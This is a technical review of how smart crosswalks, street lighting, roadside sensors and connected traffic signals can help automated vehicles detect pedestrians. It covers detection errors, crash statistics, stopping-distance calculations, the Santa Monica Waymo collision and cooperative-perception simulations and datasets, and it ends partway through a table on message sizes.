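# Smart crosswalks, street lighting and connected traffic signals as aids to automated pedestrian detection

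## How automated systems detect pedestrians and what a street can add

Pedestrian detection is the use of software to find people on foot in data from cameras, radar or other sensors. Ordinary cars use it for automatic emergency braking, in which the car brakes by itself when its software predicts a collision. Automated vehicles, which do all the driving themselves on at least some roads, depend on it all the time. Current detectors find most people who are nearby, in daylight and in full view. They do worst in the dark and when a parked van, a bus or another object blocks the sensor's view of a person, which is called occlusion.

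A city may help automated vehicles detect pedestrians by lighting its crossings better, fixing sensors to its signal poles, and connecting its signals by radio to passing vehicles. A smart crosswalk is a pedestrian crossing with sensors that detect people and trigger a light, a signal change or a message to vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Pedestrian Safety* page lists several American examples, including a camera-based detection and alert system in Virginia and a crossing warning system in Ohio. The help such equipment can give depends on which step fails inside the vehicle, so this section covers the vehicle first.

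### From sensor to brake

Five steps lead from a person in the road to a braking car: sensing, detection, tracking, prediction and braking.

Automated vehicles detect pedestrians with onboard cameras, radar and lidar. Anowar (2026), in *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety*, reviewed 39 sources and concluded that no single type of sensor copes with an urban junction in all light and weather. Cameras capture colour and fine detail at low cost, but glare, rain and darkness degrade their images. Thermal cameras record body heat and do best at night, though their images have lower resolution and little texture. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional point cloud. The two models Anowar cites have ranges of 100 and 120 metres, and heavy rain and fog reduce lidar's performance. Radar works in almost any weather and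 measures speed well, but its picture is coarse and a human body reflects little of the signal. In a field comparison in Colorado Springs, radar detected vehicles at 400 metres but misclassified pedestrians.

In the detection step, a neural network draws a box around each possible person and assigns the box a confidence score. Software then discards boxes that score below a set threshold. A lower threshold detects more people but also causes the system to mistake more objects, such as litter bins, for people.

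The car then needs the pedestrian's distance, which a single camera can estimate from the height of the box. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formula z = fS/h, where z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, S is an assumed body height (1.83 metres in the paper) and h is the height of the box in pixels. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a box 66 pixels high gives a distance of 20 metres.

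Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next to estimate speed and direction. This takes several frames, so detecting a person late also delays a reliable estimate of their speed. Prediction extends each track forward, usually by a few seconds, and compares it with the car's path. The usual measure is time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction. The car brakes when this time falls below a limit and the software's confidence in the track is high enough.

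Automatic emergency braking and automated vehicles both run this chain, but their equipment and stakes differ. In an ordinary car a person drives, and the braking system acts only in the last second or two, using a camera behind the windscreen and often a forward radar. Its designers set a high threshold for braking because a car that stops dead for a shadow may get hit from behind, and many of these systems brake less reliably at night. The sensors do face the right way for most fatal crashes. When a passenger car alone hit and killed a pedestrian in 2024, the front of the car struck the person in 92% of cases, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

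An automated vehicle has no driver to compensate if it fails to detect a pedestrian. Its sensors cover all sides and usually include lidar, though some developers rely on cameras alone. Its software tracks everyone nearby and plans its speed many seconds ahead, so it can slow down for a parked van that might hide someone. The software can easily use an outside report that a person is behind the van. Most emergency braking systems now on the road use only their own sensors and cannot receive such a report.

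### Counting the errors

A small example gives the measures that studies of detectors use. Suppose four people stand at a crossing and a detector puts out four boxes. In order of confidence these contain a person, another person, a litter bin and a third person. The fourth person is a missed detection, someone present but not reported, and the miss rate is one in four. The litter bin is a false alarm. (The same word covers a warning or a braking when no collision threatens, which a detector can cause even if every box is right.)

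Average precision combines both kinds of error. At each real person in the list, the calculation takes the share of boxes so far that were correct, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The missed person counts as zero, so the average over the four people is 0.69. If the bin had come last in the list, the score would have been 0.75, because a false detection lowers the score less when the detector is less confident in it. Mean average precision is the average of these scores over all classes of object, such as pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and ranges from 0 to 1. A box commonly counts as correct when its overlap with a hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

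Latency is the delay between an event in the street and the moment a vehicle can act on the message about it. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the message takes 0.3 seconds to reach a car moving at 50 km/h, the car travels about 4 metres in that time.

Mean average precision is a weaker measure of safety than its prominence suggests, because it scores each frame separately. A car may process thirty frames a second, and its tracker can bridge a gap of one or two. Missing one person in thirty consecutive frames is therefore far worse than missing thirty people in one frame each, but both can produce the same score.

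### Where the chain breaks

Darkness hampers detection by degrading the camera's image, which becomes noisy or, with a longer exposure, blurred. Street lamps add patches of bright and dark. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) explains that *NightOwls*, a collection of night-time images for training and testing detectors, was created because of low resolution and uneven light. General test data may include too few night images to show how well a detector works in the dark. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) applied a brightness test to 1,000 street images from a public driving dataset and found only two marked as night, so a detector could fail on both with little effect on its average score.

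Hüger, who works at the car-software company CARIAD, ranked the conditions that deserve extra testing. A person close to or behind a vehicle got the highest weight, 0.23, followed by low light at 0.19, small or distant figures at 0.15, glare at 0.11, crowds at 0.08 and motion blur at 0.05. These weights are an engineer's judgement about severity, frequency and difficulty. A language model drafted the list of conditions, and Hüger shortened it.

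On recordings from German roads, the detector of Onyenweaku and colleagues missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones. The system could also misjudge the distance to pedestrians it did find. It estimated distance both from the height of the box around a pedestrian and from a depth map, which gives the nearest surface inside the box. When a person is half hidden, that surface tends to belong to whatever is in front. In one image, the two estimates for a visible pedestrian agreed, at 10.5 and 10.7 metres, but for an occluded pedestrian the box height gave 20.8 metres and the depth map 13.6. A tracker that uses the depth-map figure starts its prediction about seven metres off.

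*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of several pedestrian detectors, found that hiding a person's legs, as a parked car does, impairs detection more than hiding other parts of the body. It also found higher miss rates for people seen from the side and for people with their legs together, which often means that they are standing still. Both findings matter at crossings, because people stand still while waiting at the kerb and are side-on to approaching cars as they walk across.

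*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) distinguishes people behind objects from people behind other people, and scores dense crowds more leniently because some of the misses there are doubtful. This seems right for braking, since a car that stops for the person in front has usually stopped for the person behind as well. But it is dangerous when someone steps out of the group, because the tracker may have no separate history for that person.

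Detectors miss small figures because the figures cover too few pixels. Hüger ran a very small detector on images he had first shrunk, and in one set of 200 images it found 100 of 1,892 annotated people and raised 58 false alarms. No car relies on so weak a detector, so these numbers are no guide to real vehicles. The detector missed a smaller share of people in the images he had picked as risky (87%) than in a random sample (96%). This is probably because he used the detector's own boxes to tag small figures, crowds and people near vehicles, so an image in which it found nobody got no such tag. Anyone who uses a detector to find its own blind spots will overlook the worst of them, which is one argument for a second sensor elsewhere in the street.

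Better training improves detection up to a point. The detector trained on German roads had a mean average precision of 0.88 on German images but 0.45 on 350 street images from Lagos. One that Onyenweaku and colleagues trained on a different European collection reached 0.74 on the same Lagos images. They also tried three standard remedies for occlusion: adding depth data, masking parts of people during training, and steering the network's attention to visible parts. None improved detection on data from outside the training set, although they ran some of the variants only once. Training also cannot help a detector find a person who is completely out of its sensor's view.

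### Three ways a street can help

Better lighting improves the sensing step. Engineers measure the light falling on a surface in lux, and light on the pedestrian's upright body matters more to a camera than light on the asphalt. A lamp helps every passing camera and human driver without any radio or software. It does little for lidar, radar and thermal cameras, which do not depend on visible light, and it cannot reveal a person behind a van.

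Street equipment can send vehicles information about pedestrians through vehicle-to-infrastructure communication (V2I), the exchange of messages between the two. A roadside sensor (a camera, thermal camera, radar or lidar fixed to a pole or signal) covers the crossing from another angle, often from above, and may have a clear view of someone the car cannot detect. Combining detections from several places into one picture is called cooperative perception. It helps only connected vehicles, which have a radio that receives the messages, whether a person or software drives them. The messages must also be correct and arrive in time.

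Signal changes and warning beacons are meant to prevent conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians rather than improve the car's perception. A sensor that detects a slow walker still in the road can keep the light red for cross traffic. Another can turn on flashing lights when someone approaches an unsignalled crossing. Vehicles need no special equipment, but their drivers or software must recognize and obey the signals.

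Anowar proposes a graded scheme that combines signals and messages. When a collision is more than 2.5 seconds away, the system only tracks. Between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, it sends an advisory and extends the pedestrian green if it is showing. Below 1.5 seconds, it holds or extends a signal phase and lights a warning beacon, and at 1 second or less it turns every signal red and broadcasts an emergency message. Nobody has yet tried the scheme on a street, and its last stage seems to come too late. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in one second. It needs about that distance to stop on a dry road with the brakes already fully on, so a driver who has yet to notice the red light will not stop in time.

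Cities can also keep parked cars from blocking the view at the corners of a junction, a practice called "daylighting". *Daylighting and Street Safety* (2025), a report by New York City's transportation department, compared 756 daylighted intersections with similar ones nearby. Where posts, planters or granite blocks kept the space clear, a pedestrian injury occurred every 3.4 years on average, compared with an estimated every 2.3 years without them. Signs alone brought no statistically significant benefit. The department suspects that an open corner encourages drivers to turn faster. Software controls an automated vehicle's turning speed, so such vehicles might benefit more from the clearer view, but the New York data cannot show whether they do.

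### One detection, from pole to car

Anowar's design mounts the sensors 4 to 6 metres up, on the arms that carry the traffic signals. If a camera there records a woman stepping out between two parked vans, a cable carries the image to a computer in the signal cabinet, the kerbside metal box that also houses the signal controller. A detector on the computer draws a box around her. Calibration data, which match each pixel to a spot on the road, are used to convert the position of her feet into map coordinates. The computer combines this position with any radar or lidar detection, links it to earlier frames, predicts her path and calculates a time to collision with each nearby vehicle.

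It does this work in the cabinet because a round trip to a distant data centre would take too long and four video streams would overload the connection. This also keeps images of passers-by at the junction.

The computer then sends a message to the roadside unit, a radio at the kerb or on a signal that exchanges messages with nearby vehicles. The radio may use the older DSRC standard or the cellular C-V2X, to which the United States is moving. A connected car receives the message, checks its digital signature and converts the woman's coordinates into a position relative to itself. If the car's own sensors have also found her, the report makes its existing track of her more precise. If they have found nobody there, the software must decide how much to trust a report that the sensors cannot confirm. A cautious design might slow the car at once but brake hard only after an onboard sensor detects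 her.

Four kinds of message matter for pedestrians:

| Message | What it carries | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Signal phase and timing (SPaT) | The state of each signal now and when it is due to change | The signal controller |
| Map (MAP) | The lanes, stop lines and crossings of the junction, and which signal governs which lane | A survey of the junction |
| Personal safety message (PSM) | The position, speed and heading of one pedestrian or cyclist | The person's own device, or roadside equipment on their behalf |
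| Sensor data sharing message (SDSM) | A list of detected objects with type, position, velocity and size | Roadside sensors, or another vehicle's sensors |

A car needs the map message to interpret the signal message, because "signal group 4 is green" is useless without the lane or crossing that group 4 governs. Together, the two messages show where people have a walk signal, but not whether anyone is there. For that, the car needs one of the other two messages. The woman between the vans will appear in a personal safety message only if she carries a suitable device or the roadside equipment sends the message for her.

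Each stage adds delay. At 30 frames a second, up to 33 milliseconds can pass before the next image captures an event, and sending messages ten times a second can add up to 100 more. Processing adds further delay, and one lidar method in Anowar's review needs about 100 milliseconds per frame just to separate moving objects from the background. Anowar took his assumptions about radio delay from the literature and did not measure the delay along the whole path.

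A camera on a pole can see a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from a car, but distant pedestrians still appear small in its images. Anowar analysed 2,400 annotated images from roadside cameras at three German intersections, and 83% of the boxes around pedestrians covered less than 2,000 pixels. A 2,000-pixel box holds a figure roughly 70 pixels tall and takes up about a fifth of one per cent of the picture. For this reason, Anowar's design gives each approach four types of sensor.

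### Where and when pedestrians die

NHTSA counted 7,080 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2024. Of these, 76% occurred in the dark, 20% in daylight and the rest at dawn or dusk. Intersections accounted for 18% and places away from intersections for 73%. The other 9% occurred in places such as pavements, road shoulders and driveways, some of which may have adjoined an intersection. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation that also uses NHTSA data, sorts the deaths into only two location groups, which raises the intersection share to 25%. It puts the share in the dark at 74%.

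In New York, by contrast, 55% of pedestrian deaths and 79% of pedestrian injuries occur at intersections, according to the City of New York (2023). The city may count a wider area as part of an intersection than NHTSA does, but even if every death in NHTSA's "other" group had occurred at an intersection, the national share would be only 27%. New York also had the lowest pedestrian death rate of the 38 large American cities in NHTSA's table, at 1.20 per 100,000 residents compared with 2.08 nationally.

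Figures for darkness in dense cities are harder to compare, because cities tend to report the time of day rather than whether it was dark. Nationally, 23% of pedestrian deaths in 2024 fell between 9 pm and midnight. The City of New York's *Manhattan Pedestrian Safety Action Plan*, from about 2015, gives the share for those hours as 15% citywide and 21% in Manhattan. The city's companion *Bronx Pedestrian Safety Action Plan* gives "overnight" shares of 21% citywide and 31% in the Bronx. Fatal crash rates in New York peak on autumn evenings, when rush hour coincides with nightfall, according to NYC DOT's *Vision Zero* (2025) announcement of a seasonal safety campaign.

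Darkness alone does not explain why such a high share of American pedestrian deaths occurs at night. In *Why Are So Many American Pedestrians Dying at Night?*, Badger, Blatt and Katz (2023) found that the share is much lower in Canada and Australia, and that the American rise in pedestrian deaths since about 2009 has been steepest after dark, for reasons that remain unclear. Better lamps and sensors may address only part of the cause.

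Signal cabinets stand at intersections, so even by the widest count, sensors and radios installed there can cover the sites of little more than a quarter of the country's pedestrian deaths and just over half of New York's. Mid-block crossings can also have sensors and beacons, but many pedestrians die where there is no crossing.

San Francisco's pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened in a range of circumstances. The San Francisco Department of Public Health's *Vision Zero Traffic Fatalities* (2025) reports 24 of them. It also reports that 44% of all the city's traffic deaths that year, including those of drivers and riders, occurred between 10 pm and 6 am. At 5:18 one January morning, a minivan driver went through a green light and hit a man in the crosswalk. A sensor on the signal pole might have helped in a case like that. Eight days later, again before dawn, a pickup driver hit a man who was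 lying in the road. In March, a speeding driver went onto the pavement and killed four people at a bus shelter, a crash that equipment at a crossing could hardly have prevented.

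## Calculations and simulations of what an earlier warning is worth

A car that learns of a pedestrian sooner has more road left in which to brake. How much road it needs depends on its speed, its reaction time and its brakes:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers at speed v before the brakes act. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives the second term.

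### A man behind a van

A car moving at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) travels about 12 metres before stopping if its system takes 0.3 seconds to react and its brakes slow it at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. It covers 3.3 metres while reacting and 8.8 metres while braking.

If a man steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, the car has 6.7 metres left when the brakes engage. It hits him at a speed of √(v² − 2a × 6.7), or about 20 km/h, where v is the car's speed before braking and a is its deceleration.

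If a roadside sensor detects the man 1.5 seconds before the car's own sensors could, and the message takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the car is still 23 metres away when it gets the message. It stops 11 metres short of him.

It could have managed with much less. The car was 2.1 metres short, and it covers that distance in about 0.2 seconds, so the message has to arrive only 0.2 seconds before the car's own sensors find the man. With a latency of 0.3 seconds, the roadside sensor must detect him half a second before they do. The same calculation at other speeds, with the man again appearing at 10 metres, gives:

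| Speed | Stopping distance | Impact speed without a message | How much earlier the message must arrive | How much earlier the roadside sensor must detect him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7.5 m | No impact | Not needed | Not needed |
| 40 km/h | 12 m | 20 km/h | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| 50 km/h | 18 m | 38 km/h | 0.6 s | 0.9 s |
| 60 km/h | 25 m | 52 km/h | 0.9 s | 1.2 s |

At 40 km/h on a wet road that allows braking of only 4 m/s², the message must arrive 0.8 seconds earlier instead of 0.2. Without a warning, a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit the man at the full 40 km/h. With the same roadside warning as the automated car, the driver would still hit him at 20 km/h, because the slower reaction uses up all the time the message gained.

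The van also limits how early a useful warning can come. A van is about two metres wide, and a man walking at 1.4 m/s takes 1.5 seconds to pass in front of it. To give 1.5 seconds' warning, the system must therefore detect him as he leaves the kerb. To warn any earlier, it would have to predict from his movements on the pavement that he will cross, which will cause false alarms. A child running at 3 m/s covers the same two metres in 0.7 seconds. A warning of 0.7 seconds is enough for a car at 40 km/h to stop. A car at 50 km/h would still hit the child, but at about 21 km/h instead of 38 km/h.

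### The Santa Monica collision

A crash in California closely resembled this textbook case. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, described the collision in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five cars were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. She reported minor injuries.

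NHTSA (2026) described the SUV as double-parked in its notice opening an investigation, but the NTSB, drawing on video from the school and the car, placed it in the queue.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB account confirms the initial speed but does not give the impact speed.

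With braking of 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and stopping takes 4.1. The car was about half a metre short, and braking 0.07 seconds sooner would have made up the difference. Allowing 0.3 seconds of latency, a roadside sensor would have had to detect her a little under 0.4 seconds before the car did. If she ran at 3 m/s, she needed about 0.7 seconds to pass in front of the car she had left, so a sensor with a view of that space could probably have warned the Waymo in time, with little to spare. But she crossed mid-block, and the nearby junction had a stop sign, so there were no traffic signals there on which to mount a sensor.

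A lower speed would have had the same effect. A 15 mph school zone ended about 12 metres before the crash site. At 15 mph, if the girl had appeared at the same distance, the car would have stopped more than half a metre short of her. She came from the left and the car struck her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its path and might have got clear if it had arrived slightly later.

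In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have had an impact speed of 14 mph. At equal braking force, that means braking about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo did. The model places the human in "this same situation", but a careful driver might have passed a line of cars outside a school more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo was appropriately cautious, including in its speed.

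### Errors in the message

A pedestrian's reported position is out of date by the time the message arrives. During a 0.3-second delay, a person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 0.42 metres, and a child running at 3 m/s moves 0.9 metres.

Some systems are faster than the 0.3 seconds assumed here. *CooperDrive* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shared detected objects between real vehicles at junctions with blocked views, with an average end-to-end latency of 89 milliseconds. The roadside positioning system in *Ufil* (2026) had a median latency below 100 milliseconds in simulation and on a small-scale test track, with occasional longer delays when messages arrived in bursts. A street installation may be slower, depending on its camera. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (Turkcan, 2026) estimates 50 to 100 milliseconds for a camera wired directly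 to its computer, and up to 200 under strain. Cameras that compress video and send it over a network can take longer.

If the message includes velocity, a receiving car can correct for the delay by multiplying the velocity by the message's age and adding the result to the reported position. Turkcan tested this correction, and a version that also accounts for acceleration, in simulations with camera delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds. The velocity correction was sufficient, and the version with acceleration did worse because acceleration estimates from noisy positions are very noisy. Neither version can correct for a pedestrian's change of mind. If a man stops at the kerb just after the camera records him, the correction places him 0.42 metres into the road.

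Turkcan calculated that a single wide-angle camera 3.7 metres up would misplace a pedestrian straight ahead by up to 0.25 metres and one far to the side by up to 0.35 metres. These figures come from the geometry of the lens and assume flat ground. They leave out uncertainty in the car's own position, and if that is a metre, the camera's error hardly matters.

Clock errors also shift the reported position. *Boxi* (2025), a paper on robot sensors, gives the error as speed multiplied by the time offset (e = v × Δt). If the roadside clock is wrong by 0.1 seconds, the car misjudges the message's age and misplaces a walking person by 0.14 metres. The error is far larger if the car's software uses the timestamp to look up the car's own position, because at 40 km/h the car moves 1.1 metres in that time. A slow clock also makes new messages look old. If a car discards anything more than a second old,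 it will discard every message from a roadside unit whose clock is a second slow.

Designers can reduce these errors but not remove them. The roadside network in *CoInfra* (2025) synchronizes all its clocks with a central server and records when each image was taken. When a message arrives late, the server moves the detected object's position forward along its estimated path and assigns the detection a lower confidence.

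Without any correction, a walking person could appear about 0.8 metres from their true position. The delay contributes 0.42 metres, the camera 0.25 and the clock 0.14. This error matters little when the position is used to decide whether a car 40 metres away should slow down. But it can make someone waiting at the kerb appear to be in the traffic lane, so the uncorrected position is a poor basis for an emergency stop.

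### Why presence alone is not enough

The simplest message a smart crosswalk can send is that someone is in the crosswalk. This is informative at a quiet crossing, but it gives a car almost no new information at a busy one, where it is nearly always true.

If people arrive at a 12-metre crossing at random, one every 3 seconds on average, and walk at 1.4 m/s, each person is on the crossing for 8.6 seconds. The crossing is empty e^(−8.6/3), or about 6%, of the time, so a message that someone is on it would be true 94% of the time. Any one 3-metre traffic lane, however, is occupied only 51% of the time. A car that stops whenever the message is true will hardly ever get through, and the equipment is useless if the car ignores the message. With one person every five minutes, the crossing is occupied 3% of the time, and the same message is a good reason to slow down.

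A pedestrian's direction matters as much as her position. Suppose a woman is 30 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h and 4 metres to the right of its path. If she walks towards the path at 1.4 m/s, she and the car will come within 0.2 metres of each other. If she walks away at the same speed, they will get no closer than 7.7 metres. A message that reports only her presence, or her exact position without her direction, would be the same in both cases.

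Turkcan simulated 24 scripted encounters between cyclists and pedestrians to measure how much a roadside warning system gains from using motion as well as distance. A rule that gave a warning whenever the two were within 10 metres of each other correctly stayed silent in 70% of the safe frames. Also requiring the cyclist to be approaching removed most of the false alarms, raising that figure to 97%. Both rules detected fewer than 60% of the dangerous frames. Extending the second rule's range to about 25 metres gave earlier warnings and raised detection to 93%, while the system still stayed silent in 92% of the safe frames. The gains may be smaller on a real street, because Turkcan tuned the longer-range rule on the same 24 encounters.

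An even more selective approach is to tell a car only about objects it has not reported. Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, simulated a service that compares the objects near a car with those the car has reported. For each missing object, the service calculates how close it will come to the car over the next 10 seconds, assuming constant speeds. If the distance is under 5 metres, the service sends the object's position, heading and speed, and the car decides what to do. The simulations covered only vehicles hidden by buildings, but the method would suit a crowded crossing, where most people pose no collision risk to any particular car.

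They also varied how often the service checked for danger and how many of its messages failed to arrive. Losing 80% of the messages hardly mattered with ten checks a second, but with one check a second it removed most of the benefit at 100 to 120 km/h. This is because, if each message is lost independently, the chance of losing every message in a given second is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, at ten messages a second and 80% at one. Real radio interference can block many messages in a row, and frequent repetition then helps less.

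### CarlaNCAP

*CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed recent simulation of pedestrians and roadside sensors. It recreates test scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, at a junction in the driving simulator CARLA. In most of the pedestrian tests, the car drives at 20 to 60 km/h and the person walks at 5 km/h. The car and twelve roadside units, mounted about 7 metres up on lamp posts and traffic lights, record the scene ten times a second.

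A standard detector then searches the camera images. The simulation counts a collision as avoided if the detector finds the person in three consecutive frames early enough for the car to stop. It allows 25 milliseconds for processing and communication, and assumes braking at 7.72 m/s².

| Pedestrian scenario | Car's own camera | Best single roadside unit | All roadside units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging from behind parked vehicles | 66% avoided | 100% | Not reported |
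| Child emerging from behind an obstruction | About 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Crossing as the car turns | About 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Walking along the road ahead of the car | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports that the car avoided 33% of collisions alone and up to 100% with roadside help. The 33% comes from a test with a cyclist hidden by a wall, so 60 to 66% is the fairer baseline for pedestrians who step out from behind something. The cyclist results are also less stable than the abstract suggests. Two single units avoided every collision in the first set of runs, but in an extended set, no single unit or car camera avoided more than 31% of collisions with a crossing cyclist.

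The placement of the units made a large difference. In the first scenario, at least one unit detected the pedestrian in 99% of the frames, compared with 14% for the car. But four of the twelve units prevented no collisions, because they faced the approach roads and the pedestrian was outside their view. When a cyclist crossed the path of a turning car, all twelve units together did no better than the car.

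Turkcan also found that adding a second camera on the other side of a crossing raised the share of dangerous frames detected by 10 to 13 percentage points. His formula treats the two cameras' misses as independent, which overstates the benefit if darkness or rain affects both.

The 25-millisecond message delay in *CarlaNCAP* looks too short, but it probably has little effect on the results. At ten frames a second, waiting for three detections already takes at least 0.2 seconds. If the message delay were 0.3 seconds, a car at 60 km/h would travel another 4.6 metres before the warning arrived, but the best-placed units had the pedestrian in view almost the whole time.

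A more important assumption is that every detection justifies braking. Each scenario ends in a collision unless the car stops, and the scoring does not penalise stopping for someone who walks up to the kerb and waits. The simulation therefore measures whether a roadside unit can detect a person in time. The high scores do not show whether the car can solve the harder problem of telling which people on the pavement are about to step out.

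Night-time changed the results by less than 3 percentage points in most cases. Gamerdinger and colleagues attribute this to the simulated street lamps and headlights, so the finding does not apply to badly lit roads.

### When the car has to act on the message

In other simulations, the message changes how the car drives. In *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a simulated car approached a crossing pedestrian at 54 km/h. It hit the pedestrian when it received no messages, but when messages arrived instantly and never failed, it began braking about a second earlier and avoided the collision.

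But this outcome results almost entirely from setting the range of the car's own sensor at 20 metres. By the stopping-distance formula, a car at that speed with a 0.3-second reaction time and braking of 7 m/s² needs 20.6 metres to stop. Nothing blocks the car's view, and many real sensors reach several times as far, so a car with one of them could have stopped without any message.

In a tougher test, Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, deleted the pedestrians from the car's own detections in 72 simulated scenarios, so that it could learn of them only from outside. Driving software without outside help had a collision in 50 scenarios. An existing system, trained to use shared sensor data, had 32 collisions, up from 19 when the car could detect pedestrians itself. The researchers' own system had 19, up from 17.

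The difference comes from how each system uses the message. The existing one learned by imitating recorded driving. Li and colleagues checked 7,158 occasions when the expert driver braked in such training data. The car could detect the cause itself in 97.7% of them, and in none was the cause a road user ahead that only the roadside unit detected. A system trained on these data has almost no chance to learn to brake for something it cannot detect itself.

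CoSel therefore keeps the message out of the learned driving software. That software proposes several paths and speeds, and a separate program predicts where everyone nearby will go, including people whom only a roadside unit has reported. If the preferred plan's collision risk is too high, the car takes the closest safe alternative, usually the same path at a lower speed.

Even so, the vehicle crashed in about a quarter of the scenarios, and nearly as often when its own detections were intact. Most of the remaining collisions therefore had causes other than missing detections, so a better roadside sensor would not prevent them.

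### How many vehicles need a radio

A message helps only if the approaching car can receive it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, estimated how the benefit grows as more vehicles connect. They used recorded movements at intersections in four Chinese cities to work out when vehicles or roadside structures would block one road user's view of another. Their risk score adds up the time one road user stays hidden from another, with more weight when the two are close and moving fast relative to each other. The table covers the worst tenth of cases between vehicles and people on foot or on bicycles, motorcycles or tricycles.

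| Share of vehicles connected | Risk removed, range across the four cities | Chance that two given vehicles are both connected |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8–12% | 6% |
| 50% | 19–25% | 25% |
| 75% | 37–54% | 56% |
| 90% | 58–80% | 81% |
| 100% | Almost all | 100% |

The last column, a simple multiplication, explains most of the pattern. In this simulation only vehicles share detections, so one connected vehicle must see the pedestrian and another must need the information. This is rare when few vehicles are connected. The estimates are optimistic because the simulation assumes that messages arrive instantly and that the risk falls to zero as soon as a vehicle receives one.

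In a second version, connected vehicles broadcast to all other vehicles. This removed more risk with 25% of vehicles broadcasting than the first version did with 75% connected. It generously assumes that every vehicle has a receiver and that human drivers respond to the warnings.

*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) reports simulations of emergency braking between vehicles in which combining radios with driver-assistance systems improved safety at lower shares of equipped cars than either technology did alone.

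Because a roadside sensor is always at its crossing and can send to every car in range, its benefit rises in direct proportion to the share of cars that can receive its messages. If one car in ten has a radio, the sensor can help in at most about one in ten of the encounters where a warning would prevent a crash.

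## Recorded data from roadside and vehicle sensors combined

To test cooperative perception on real pedestrians and sensors, which may not behave as a simulation's programmers expect, researchers drive a car fitted with sensors through a junction while sensors on poles record the same scene. Annotators label the people and vehicles in the recording. The researchers then run a detector on the car's data alone and again with the roadside data added. The difference in score measures what the roadside data contributes.

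### From a street to a score

Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues (2025), in *UrbanIng-V2X*, recorded data from two cars and seven sensor poles at three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each car carried six cameras and a lidar. The poles had thermal cameras, and all but one also had lidars. From about eight hours of recordings, the team chose 34 scenes of 20 seconds each, eight at night.

All the sensors need a common clock and a common map. Even then, two lidars hit the same object at slightly different moments, because each takes a fraction of a second to complete a sweep. An object moving at 50 km/h can appear in two places up to 0.7 metres apart. Annotators drew a three-dimensional box around each object in the combined lidar data ten times per second of recording, which produced 712,000 boxes.

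The test counts only objects with at least five lidar points in the combined data, so a person no lidar reached does not count as a missed detection.

The first large collection of this kind, DAIR-V2X (2022), covers 28 junctions in Beijing, with one car and one set of roadside sensors at a time. Its extension, V2X-Seq, contains 95 scenes of 10 to 20 seconds (*Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction*, 2026) and has a timing error of 30 milliseconds (*CATS-V2V*, 2025). Researchers still use DAIR-V2X, but often only to evaluate vehicle detection. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (Zhao, Tang and Zhang, 2026) found that the roadside view in DAIR-V2X raised average precision for cars from 0.69 to 0.76.

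### Three ways to combine the data

The survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) distinguishes three methods by what the sensors share.

Early fusion combines raw measurements. If a car's lidar and a roadside lidar each record a few points on a half-hidden pedestrian, a detector using all the points may find the person when neither set would be enough alone. This method is sensitive to delay and misalignment, because points recorded at different moments or placed slightly wrong can blur or double the person's outline.

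In intermediate fusion, the car and the roadside computer each use a neural network to convert sensor measurements into features, typically a grid of numbers that describes the scene from above. The car merges the grids and then looks for objects. Its software must interpret the roadside computer's features, which is difficult if different companies built the two systems.

Late fusion combines finished detections, which are lists of boxes with positions and confidence scores. It works across different makes of equipment and needs the least data, but it cannot recover a person whom neither detector found. The software must also decide whether two boxes show the same person.

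Luo, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, measured the size of the messages in data from three cars and a roadside unit in Sydney. Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *CooperScene*, measured how fast commercial C-V2X radios could carry such data between three cars and a roadside unit. A 10-megabyte message took 64 seconds, or about 1.25 megabits per second. Together, the two studies show how far most methods are from working over such a radio:

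| Method | What each sender shares | Message size in *Mixed Signals*, uncompressed | Sending time at 1.25 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Raw lidar points | 7.8 MB | 50 s |
| Intermediate fusion | Features | 4.2–19.4 MB | 27–124 s |
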